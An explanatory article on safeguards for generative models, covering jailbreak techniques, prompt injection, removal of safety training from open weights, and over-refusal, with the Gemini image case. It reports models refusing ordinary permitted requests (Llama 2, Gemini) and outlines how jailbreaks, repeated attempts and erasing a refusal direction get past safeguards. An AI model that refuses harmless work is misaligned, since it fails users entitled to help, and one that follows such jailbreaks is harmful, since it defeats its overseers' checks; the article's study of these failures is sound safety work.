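# Safety guardrails for generative models: resisting jailbreaks without blocking legitimate use

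## What guardrails on generative models are and the two ways they fail

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request, using patterns learned from very large collections of existing material. Those collections include content that a developer does not want the model to pass on, such as working malware or instructions for growing a dangerous virus. A capable model can also produce harmful material that nobody has written before. Guardrails, or safeguards, are the measures that keep a model from producing such content. Some change the model itself, while others filter its inputs and outputs.

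Guardrails fail in two ways. A person can deliberately get forbidden content out of the system with one or more inputs, known as a jailbreak. Or the system can refuse a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal. A developer can usually reduce one failure by accepting more of the other, so evaluators need to measure both. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails for language models, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) criticized evaluators for mostly judging a guardrail by the attacks it stopped, often leaving out the harmless requests it blocked and the delay and computation it added.

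### The layers a request meets

Suppose someone pastes server code into a chatbot and asks whether a flaw in it would let an outsider take over the machine. A security engineer needs the answer to decide how quickly to fix the flaw, but an intruder who wants to break in may ask the same question in the same words. Help that serves both of them is called "dual-use", and most of the hard cases in this subject involve help of this kind.

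A developer may have applied one guardrail long before the request arrived. A language model acquires most of its core knowledge in pre-training, the first phase, when it learns to predict text from trillions of word fragments ("tokens"), and a developer can delete documents on a dangerous subject before that phase begins. This suits subjects with reasonably clear edges. Code is a poor candidate because knowing how programs break is so close to knowing how to write them well. Even *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which argues for the method, acknowledges that filtering dual-use information is hard to get right. The chatbot in the example almost certainly has the knowledge to answer.

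In refusal training, which follows pre-training, the developer trains the model on requests paired with suitable responses and rewards it for declining some requests or answering only the safe part. This shifts the probabilities of the words the model produces rather than adding an explicit rule. Because most products choose words partly at random, a model may decline a request once and answer it the next time.

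The model also receives text that the user did not write. The system prompt contains instructions that the developer, or a business building on the developer's model, places before the conversation, such as what role the assistant has and which subjects it should avoid. Changing the system prompt is much faster than retraining the model. But the model receives it as text, like the user's message, and only training makes the model give it priority. Image generators often add prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands a short request into a detailed description before the image model receives it. The rewriter can remove a forbidden element or add something the user never asked for, and the user may not see either change.

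Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that label a request or an answer as allowed or not. Wang and colleagues sort them by when they act. A check on the input can block a request before the large model runs, but it has only the request to go on. A check on the output can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, but it makes the user wait. Some classifiers judge the request and the answer together. The simplest filters match keywords, which takes little compute but is easy to evade. The most elaborate use a second language model to reason about what the user is after, and they take the most compute.

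A third kind of check works while the model is generating. Each of a language model's internal stages produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation, but only someone with access to the model's internals can run it. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post about the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, mentions "activation classifiers" for cyber abuse, which the company introduced with the preceding model generation, GPT-5.6. *Explained*, Kumari's article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, says OpenAI's version can interrupt an answer midway and block the model from using its tools.

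The safeguards described so far apply to a single exchange, while account monitoring covers many. This matters because, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, a user can combine individually permissible steps, spread over sessions, accounts and products, into something harmful. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests and gives its monitors more of the surrounding conversation. Staff and automated systems also review activity afterwards and ban accounts. Trusted access loosens safeguards for people who have proved who they are and what they need the model for. OpenAI's programme for defensive security work is called Daybreak Blue. In the example, the engineer might get a full test of the flaw through that programme, while an unknown account gets an explanation and a repair. Trusted access is the only layer that tries to distinguish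 the engineer from the intruder by identity, but an intruder can take over a trusted account.

### What remains when users hold the weights

A model's weights are a very large file of numbers produced by training, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish this file. People who run the model on their own computers don't have to load the developer's system prompt or use its classifiers and probes, and the developer can't monitor their accounts or check their identities. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the governance organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, conclude that safety training is then the only mitigation that still applies, and that it is easy to remove. Fine-tuning, a short spell of further training, can undo it with a small number of harmful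 examples, and even fine-tuning for innocent purposes can weaken it. Each misuser doesn't need the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else.

The main solution proposed is to filter pre-training data, since fine-tuning cannot simply restore knowledge a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspect documents. In the milder version of the pipeline, a small classifier then cleared some of the flagged documents in the final stretch of training data. The stricter version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers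 saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. The margin is impressive, but the models were small, and a serious adversary could exceed the attack's roughly 17 hours on two graphics processors. The test also measured the ability to do damage only indirectly, through multiple-choice and fill-in questions about harmless related knowledge.

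O'Brien and colleagues also found that when they gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage well. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They reasonably note that a person who can already find the passage with a search engine gains little from a model that repeats it.

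Glarou and Jaggi (2026) extended this idea in *DETER* by alternating ordinary pre-training on filtered data with steps that drive the model away from the unwanted subject. They tested this with medical text in a one-billion-parameter model, and an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Some developers already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. When the study began, no one had tested how well this filtering resists fine-tuning.

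The other option is to delay or narrow the release, because a developer can't recall weights once they are published. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners for evaluation in controlled settings, then to general access, with the weights released last.

### How jailbreaks get past safety training

Most explanations of jailbreaks still go back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which traced them to two causes. The first, mismatched generalization, occurs because safety training covers less ground than pre-training, so a model can understand and carry out kinds of requests it was never trained to refuse. The second, competing objectives, occurs because developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse, so an attacker can set up a situation where refusing conflicts with its other training.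 Attacks based on these two ideas worked against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the strongest models of spring 2023, on all 32 harmful requests taken from the developers' own earlier red-teaming (attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses).

The known techniques fall into a handful of classes. In *role-play framing*, the user wraps the request in a story, a persona or a professional pretext. This is the most familiar case of competing objectives, because the model has learned to stay in a role and to help self-declared researchers. *Disguised wording* keeps the same request but puts it in code, odd spellings or a language in which the developer did little safety training. The model can decipher the message, but its safety training didn't cover examples that looked like it. A small classifier in front of the model may do even worse because it is less able to decipher the message.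 For that reason, Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

*Splitting a request up* exploits the fact that each fragment may be a permissible question on its own. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could add such fragments to the safety training. That would help against the attack, but the model would then also refuse ordinary people, who ask many of the same questions for ordinary reasons. *Gradual escalation* stretches over a conversation, with every message going slightly further than the one before. No single step looks like much of a change, and the model's own earlier answers become part of the text that it continues. Kumari reports that Microsoft described one such technique, called Crescendo, in 2024 and found it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Guardrails that follow the whole session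 are the natural counter, but they require more computing.

*Automated search* tries many variants of a request instead of relying on the attacker's ingenuity. A program generates the variants, observes which come closer to getting an answer, and builds on those. Sometimes another language model writes the variants, but random changes can be enough. The search works because there are practically endless ways to phrase a request, while any training set is finite. Attackers also combine these classes of attack. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

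Wei and colleagues expected that making models larger would not fix either cause alone. Developers have since made progress by training directly against attacks. OpenAI reports that on its own cyber jailbreak evaluations, its model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The outer layers must handle the remaining 8.5%.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim of a third party who has planted hostile text in a web page, email or file that the model processes on the user's behalf. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a mailbox might find a message with instructions to forward the mailbox's contents to a stranger. A filter on the user's words would miss this attack because the user's request is innocent. OpenAI also counts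 "direct" injection, where a user tries to override the developer's instructions. For the third-party kind, OpenAI's system card reports a test on a set of 1,810 attacks with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacks on AI systems. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

### One threshold, two error rates

A classifier scores how likely an exchange is to be harmful, say between 0 and 1, and its operator picks a threshold above which the system blocks the exchange. The detection rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it blocks. Because some harmful and harmless exchanges get similar scores, lowering the threshold blocks more of both, and raising it blocks fewer of both. Improving both rates at once requires a classifier that separates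 the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges more cleanly.

Refusal training has no such setting to adjust, but it involves the same trade-off. In OpenAI's biology tests, the share of unsafe answers to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra, while over-refusal of harmless biology questions doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI claims in the system card that both measures improved in its general tests, which may well be true, but it is more cautious in biology. It also favored caution in Astra's cyber safeguards, and told users to expect more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, including interruptions to legitimate defensive work.

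Whether a false positive rate of 0.5% is negligible depends on the base rate, which is the share of exchanges that are harmful. Take a hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier that detects 95% of the harmful ones. It blocks 95 harmful exchanges and misses 5. It also blocks 0.5% of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges, or about 50,000.

| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
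|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Cutting the false positive rate tenfold spares 45,000 people an unjustified refusal, but more than 98% of the blocks are still wrong. For about half of its blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only one harmless exchange in 100,000. Most blocks are wrong because harmful exchanges are so rare, not because the classifier is defective. If one exchange in a hundred were harmful instead of one in a hundred thousand, the same classifier, with a 0.5% false positive rate, would be right in about two blocks out of three.

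These figures show that a single flag is poor evidence against a person, and that a company that bans accounts after one flag will mostly ban innocent people. The guardrail may still be worth using. If each of the 95 exchanges could have helped somebody build a weapon, 50,000 refusals may be justified.

An average false positive rate also hides how unevenly the errors fall on users. If they were spread evenly, a rate of 0.5% would give someone with 20 exchanges a day one wrong block every ten days. But the errors cluster around the threshold, among the harmless requests that most resemble harmful ones, so virologists and security engineers are wrongly blocked far more often than people who want a recipe. For the same reason, a false positive rate means little unless we know which harmless requests were tested. A developer that tests on everyday chat will get a much lower rate than one that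 tests on questions from a biology department.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a guardrail stops 99% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 100 attempts and 95% in 300. A success rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many attempts it allows. The 8.5% that Gray Swan's attacks achieved against Astra within 15 attempts would correspond to roughly 0.6% per attempt if all the scenarios were equally hard and the attempts independent.

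In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed that repeated attempts could often get past the guardrails of leading models of the time. They took 159 harmful requests, submitted many versions of each with small random changes, and checked the apparent successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models then available, complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was submitted once, unchanged. It complied with 41% within 100 varied attempts per request and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, another leading model, 100 attempts per request succeeded for half the requests and cost nine dollars in total.

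Those numbers do not fit the simple formula. If every request had the same chance per try, 41% after 100 tries would imply a chance of about 0.5% each time, and 10,000 tries would almost always succeed. The actual rate was 78%, because some requests succeed after a few attempts while others still fail after thousands. Hughes and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a power law, to the results and used it to forecast the success rate at 10,000 tries from the first 1,000, to within a few percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law and argues that averaging over requests of unequal difficulty accounts for most of the curve's shape. Either way, the formula is right that repeated tries make success more likely, but it predicts poorly for any particular request.

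Repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to detect, provided somebody is monitoring use. At a 1% chance per try, each success takes 100 tries on average, so a person who needs ten separate answers to complete a dangerous project will make about 1,000 attempts. OpenAI relies on this for biology. According to its system card, it is less concerned about a single answer that slips past one layer because it hypothesizes that a real threat would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, during which refusals, blocks and bans add up. Attackers who run downloaded weights avoid this protection, and only patience and electricity limit how many times they can try.

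### Layers that fail together

Safety engineers combine imperfect barriers, a practice called defence in depth. The share of attacks that gets past two classifiers is the share the first misses multiplied by the share *of those* that the second also misses. If each classifier misses 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, the pair misses 5% of 5%, which is 0.25%, or one attack in 400. If the second instead misses 40% of the attacks that get past the first, the pair misses 2%, eight times as many. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 5%, so the second classifier adds no protection.

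Different layers are likely to fail on some of the same inputs. Two classifiers trained on similar examples in plain English will probably both miss the same disguised wording, and the model's refusal training may miss it too. An attacker who adapts to the system will look for inputs on which all the layers fail. OpenAI says that it trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers and offline measures "to decorrelate our safeguards", though the system card gives no figure for the remaining correlation. Layers that work on different principles are more likely to fail on different inputs. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, data filtering withstood the fine-tuning that defeated circuit breaking, while circuit breaking withstood supplied text, which filtering could not. An attacker who used both routes in sequence still got through.

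When any layer can block a request, each extra layer can add false positives for ordinary users. Two layers that each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless exchanges will together block almost 1% if their errors are independent. This independence makes a stack of guardrails hard to break, but it also makes a harmless request more likely to be blocked.

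## Google's Gemini image generator: a bias correction that produced new errors

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. Gemini had drawn Black and Asian people as German soldiers from 1943, and it had refused plainly harmless requests. Google had been trying to correct image models' bias toward showing mostly white people. OpenAI had made a similar series of corrections to its image generator, DALL·E 2, in 2022, and had described the early steps in unusual detail.

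### A filter that removed more women than men

Before training DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, OpenAI wanted to remove the violent and sexual ones so that the model would never learn to make them. It built classifiers, starting from a few hundred examples per category, and set their thresholds to catch nearly all such images. OpenAI reasoned that a developer can always teach a model more later but has great trouble making it forget. As a result, the filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

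To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men. OpenAI suggested that pictures of women on the internet may be sexualised more often, so that even an accurate filter removes more of them, and that the classifiers may themselves have been biased. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%, which supported the idea that they were responsible.

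The solution was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset has 100 photos of cats and 100 of dogs, and a filter removes 50 cats and 75 dogs. Two thirds of the remaining photos show cats, so a model trained on them will draw too many cats. Counting each remaining dog photo twice restores the balance.

OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, so it didn't have to name the groups by hand. If the classifier gave an image an 80% probability of being unfiltered, images of that sort were four times as common in the unfiltered data (0.8 divided by 0.2), and the image got a weight of 4. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, a linear probe on top of a small model, because a strong one might have learned the filter's rule. With the weights applied, "woman" and "man" both returned to within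 about 1% of their original frequency.

### From the data to the prompt

Re-weighting could only undo the filter's effects. The unfiltered copy of GLIDE had also drawn mostly male CEOs, and people who tried DALL·E 2 from April 2022 soon reported biased images. In July OpenAI added a correction outside the model for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". It claimed that users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluation, and the company did not describe the test or the technique in its announcement.

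Users worked out that DALL-E 2 was adding words to their prompts. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", apparently because the system had added hidden words to the end. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected to the secrecy, and Sandra Wachter of Oxford called the whole approach "a sticking plaster".

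OpenAI documented the method openly for the next version. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT rewrites prompts, partly as a guardrail. It removes the names of public figures, replaces brands with generic objects, and adds descriptions of people where the user gave none. OpenAI also loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent training images, partly to reduce the bias against images of women that those filters had caused.

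OpenAI reported that early versions of the rewriter changed details that users had specified, put people into scenes that had none, and gave human features to things that weren't human. A second rewriting step would have reduced the errors, but OpenAI left it out because it was slower and more complicated. The released system scored 64.0 on OpenAI's internal measure of how well the rewriting matched its guidelines, while the best version with a second step scored 77.1. These scores are only useful for comparing versions.

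### Gemini in February 2024

Google launched image generation in Gemini at the start of February 2024, using Imagen 2. By the end of the month, screenshots of the results had gone viral on X. The Washington Post (2024) described one post in which a request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" returned a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, another darker-skinned man and an Asian man, all in colonial dress. The same account showed an Indian woman as pope. Other people complained that Gemini would not draw white people at all, which Gizmodo (2024) called an "apparent refusal".

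On Wednesday 21 February Google admitted that the feature was "missing the mark". On Thursday it announced that it would pause all images of people, in a notice reproduced by Fortune (2024). On Friday a senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), explained the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, naming two separate faults.

Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when asked for football players, for example, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, and denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse images of any group.

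It remains unclear how common either fault was. Raghavan gave no rates, and viral screenshots are a poor sample because people share the results that shock them. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter tried six prompts with no historical setting, including ones for a teacher, an engineer and a gay couple, and got images of white people.

### How rewriting could produce a Black soldier of the Wehrmacht

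Raghavan wrote of "tuning" without saying what Google had tuned. The claim that Gemini rewrote prompts is a reasonable inference by outsiders. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) based it partly on the resemblance to OpenAI's method and partly on a user's claim to have got Gemini to describe its own instructions. The user's claim is weak evidence because a chatbot can invent such a description.

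If Gemini did work this way, a request for a German soldier in 1943 would go wrong at the rewriting step. The rewriter would find no word for race in the prompt, class the request as underspecified, and add a description, perhaps "South Asian", to make the people in the pictures more varied. The image model would then draw a South Asian German soldier, as instructed. A person reading "German soldier in 1943" would infer a good deal about how he looked, but a rule that looks only for explicit words can't do that. The better the image model follows its prompt, the more reliably the mistake appears in the picture.

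Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, gave the Washington Post this explanation and one alternative, which was that Google might have generated more images than it showed and put those of people with darker skin first. Reordering alone could produce four non-white Founding Fathers out of four only if the batch already contained at least four, which seems unlikely without some instruction to draw them.

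In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that added instructions are enough to cause this kind of error. They collected 756 groups of participants in historical events, used Wikipedia to establish which races or genders had been present, and asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw the groups with and without a request for diversity. A separate classifier then labelled the faces. DALL·E 3 was right about which of seven racial groups should appear 64.9% of the time without the request and about 56.5% with it. The researchers could not include Gemini because Google had switched the feature off.

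None of this explains the refusals, and their cause is still unknown. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to Google's efforts to recalibrate the system after the historical errors, but it cites Raghavan's post, where Raghavan says only that the caution grew "over time".

### Imposed ideology or a crude rule

Elon Musk, the psychologist Jordan Peterson and many others saw the images as proof that Google was forcing its politics on users. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described Gemini as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". Part of this charge is true, because Google had chosen who should appear in its pictures. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, defended that choice as a company principle, saying image generation should "reflect our global user base". Any such target is a value judgment, since a developer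 could equally aim for the population of the user's country or the real make-up of the profession shown. OpenAI conceded in its DALL·E 3 system card that its choice might not match the make-up of any particular culture.

Many researchers thought Google was right to intervene but did it badly. Image models learn from web pictures that come mainly from the United States and Europe, and they can exaggerate the stereotypes in those pictures. The Washington Post had asked Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open model, for images of a person receiving social services and got only non-white people, although 63% of food stamp recipients in the United States were white. Mitchell would have preferred careful selection of the training data to repairs made after training. That is a sensible aim, but selecting data can also create bias, as it did with DALL·E 2.

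The historical pictures fit the researchers' explanation better. A picture of a Black Nazi serves no obvious agenda, and Ars Technica relayed The Verge's objection that some of the images erased the history of discrimination. Brookings notes that Meta's generator also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, which suggests a shared technique more than one company's zeal. The reported refusals to draw white people are better evidence for the critics. If Gemini drew a Black veterinarian on request but refused to draw a white one, a rule that ignored history would not explain the difference. A systematic comparison of such pairs could have settled the matter, but the pause prevented anyone from running one on the version that caused the outcry.

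### What the proposed remedies would fix

The obvious remedy for misplaced diversity is to make the correction depend on context. Ars Technica suggested exempting historical subjects. That exemption would cover the Founding Fathers but not "a pope", another prompt users complained about, because a pope is not a historical subject. The pope example also requires treating race and gender differently, because the Catholic Church bars women from the office, but several of the cardinals then considered contenders were Black men from African countries.

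Friedrich and colleagues tested a finer rule. For each prompt, they asked a language model several times which genders and races would be appropriate, then added the majority answer to the prompt for Stable Diffusion 3.5. They scored the images for precision (whether the people shown belonged there) and recall (whether any who belonged were missing). This method beat the unmodified model on both measures. Adding attributes at random raised recall but put people where they didn't belong. The test covered only 60 subjects, and some of its labels are debatable. For example, it assigns a race to Olympic medal winners.

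A language model may not know enough about less famous events. Wan and colleagues had a language model reason about the history before the image model generated a picture, then repeated the test with relevant Wikipedia passages added. For race, reasoning alone brought DALL·E 3 roughly back to its accuracy without the diversity request, and adding the passages raised it to about 69%. For gender, reasoning alone hardly helped. The test probably overstates how much the passages help, since the researchers also used Wikipedia to decide which answers were correct.

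Sensitivity to context does little to reduce over-refusal and could make it worse. A system that recognises a request as historical, racial or otherwise delicate can decline it for that reason. For example, the simplest way to avoid generating an image of a Black Wehrmacht soldier is to refuse all requests for Wehrmacht soldiers.

Test sets could catch both faults if they include the right prompts. OpenAI's published tests for DALL·E 3 checked whether the rewriter added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and in what proportions. A system can do well on those tests and still depict the Founding Fathers inaccurately. A few dozen historical prompts would probably have exposed Gemini's problem before launch. Testing for over-refusal requires a different set of prompts, made up of harmless requests that mention race or gender, including matched pairs that differ only in the group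 named. Since Gemini grew more cautious over time, Google would have had to keep running these tests after launch.

The simplest remedy, which Raghavan endorsed, is to let users specify what they want. This works only if the system follows the instruction, which over-refusal prevents. It also doesn't help users who typed "Founding Father" and thought that was specific enough. Showing them the rewritten prompt would help more, because they could see and delete the added words.

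### What Google changed, and image models since

Google announced on 28 August 2024, six months after the pause, that Gemini would again generate images of people (9to5Google, 2024). Paying subscribers got the feature first, in English. Google's *New in Gemini* lists a new model, Imagen 3, and "technical improvements", better evaluation sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles". Users could ask for changes to a picture they didn't like. Gemini would not make photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of minors. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had also promised employees that there would be structural changes and a better launch process, according to Michigan Public (2024). Google's announcement doesn't explain what determines when the new system varies the people it shows, and it gives no error rates, so outsiders can judge the system only by its pictures.

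Those pictures suggest that the old bias has returned or never went away. When Friedrich and colleagues compared nine image models in 2025, Imagen 3 and most of the others rarely put people where they didn't belong, but they showed too narrow a range of people where variety was appropriate. The exception, Adobe's Firefly, made more of Gemini's type of mistake but still got the best combined score because it did so much better on range. That score may not reassure developers who remember the reaction to Gemini in February 2024, since too little variety attracts far less attention than an image of a female pope.

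Instructions to diversify also affect models very differently. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested such instructions on pictures of occupations. With them, xAI's Grok-2 often went from showing mostly white people to showing almost none, and its chief executives, software engineers and teachers often became all female. Another model, FLUX, changed little. A developer that replaces the image model behind a rewriting rule, as Google did, therefore needs to test the rule again.

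Balestrio (2026) reports the most recent figures in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, based on 1,600 images each from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The prompts were only phrases such as "a person" and "someone". An automated classifier labelled 93.7% of the people in Google's images women and 95.9% white, with none labelled Black or Asian. OpenAI's were 96.9% white and 70.6% men, but the gender split varied widely with the wording. "A human being" gave 99.2% men, while "someone" gave 72.5% women.

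The racial labels are rough. Google's faces had measurably darker skin than OpenAI's, though Balestrio thinks make-up and lighting account for part of the difference. The study used both models through their APIs, so its results would not include the effects of any rewriting that Google does inside the Gemini app. The people in Google's images had an average apparent age of 26.5. The typical person was white, female and young, which is also how OpenAI described the people DALL·E 3 drew by default in 2023.

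## OpenAI's safe completions: replacing refusals with limited answers

Google never explained why Gemini came to refuse harmless requests for pictures. Researchers have studied the same fault much more closely in text models, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, a method intended to reduce it. Until then the company had mostly trained its models to either comply with a request or refuse it. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released that month, to give the most useful answer that was still safe.

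### Refusals triggered by a word

A model that has learned to refuse questions about killing may also refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which is programmers' term for stopping a running program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for such over-refusal with 250 harmless questions that look harmful. They cover ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. The researchers also wrote 200 harmful counterparts by changing as few words as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Without the harmful questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

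Meta's Llama 2, running with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned the user about illegal drugs. It also fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that used alarming words in an explicitly safe context, such as a game or a film, usually after recognising that context. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% of the harmless questions. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the privacy of fictional characters. A small model from Mistral refused almost none of the harmless questions but also complied with some of the most harmful questions. Adding a safety system prompt reduced its harmful answers but also made it refuse some harmless questions.

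Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models are oversensitive to certain words and phrases. Safety training would encourage this if the model should refuse most of the examples containing "kill", because it could then get nearly all of them right by reacting to the word alone.

XSTest soon became too easy. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in spring 2024, could answer nearly all 250 questions properly, according to *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced a much larger benchmark, built automatically. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each request as five prompts meant to sound dangerous but be harmless. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each prompt was harmless. If they rejected a prompt, another model answered it, and the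 prompt stayed in if the voters considered the answer safe. The resulting 80,000 prompts include a question about legitimate ways to protect one's assets from being discovered.

The voters wrongly discarded 4% of harmless prompts and accepted 16% of harmful ones, judged against expert labels. If 10% of the generated prompts were harmful, which Cui and colleagues consider an overestimate, 864 harmless and 16 harmful prompts out of every 1,000 would enter the benchmark. About 1.8% of the benchmark would then be requests that a model should refuse. The share is probably higher in the "hard" subset of about 1,000 prompts, because the researchers chose prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts.

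Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on the hard subset and on 600 plainly harmful requests. Ranking the models by how often they refused the hard prompts gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how often they refused the harmful requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical orders). Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same trade-off. The March 2023 version refused 57.4% of the hard prompts. The January 2024 version refused only 12.7% of them, but it also refused only 62% of the harmful requests.

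The correlation describes what developers had usually done and doesn't prove that they had no alternative. The GPT-4 versions refused about as few hard prompts as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo but refused many more harmful requests. Other developers also reduced over-refusal quickly. Llama 2 70B refused 96.0% of the hard prompts and Llama 3.1 70B refused 3.0%, while Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8%. Refusal rates on the hard subset exaggerate how often ordinary users met the problem. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the subset but 73% of the full collection, and even the full collection consists entirely of prompts written to provoke refusals.

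All these models were superseded long ago. OpenAI reports a much lower over-refusal rate of 2.2% for Astra in biology, but it used its own questions, which may be easier.

The most direct remedy for over-refusal is to train models to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Strong but Brittle* that attackers can exploit this training too.

### Why refusal is so coarse

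Experiments on models' activations help explain why refusals are so imprecise. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 13 open chat models, of up to 72 billion parameters, on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. At many points in each model, they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Each subtraction gives a list of numbers that can be pictured as a direction from a typical harmless request to a typical harmful one. The researchers kept the direction that had the most effect on refusals.

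Adding this direction to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models answer most of the harmful requests they had previously refused. XSTest found that a word such as "kill" makes a refusal more likely whatever the rest of the sentence means, which would happen if the word moved the activations along this direction.

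Later work showed that one direction can't be the whole mechanism behind refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons, including hate speech, missing information and tasks the model can't perform. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. With the safety direction erased, models still refused about 30–50% of the prompts unrelated to safety.

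But adding *any* of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the models refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording, such as whether a response cited a policy or asked for missing context. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Their three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and activations aren't forced in one direction when a user types an ordinary question. The result therefore shows more about how crude the available control is than about how a given refusal comes about.

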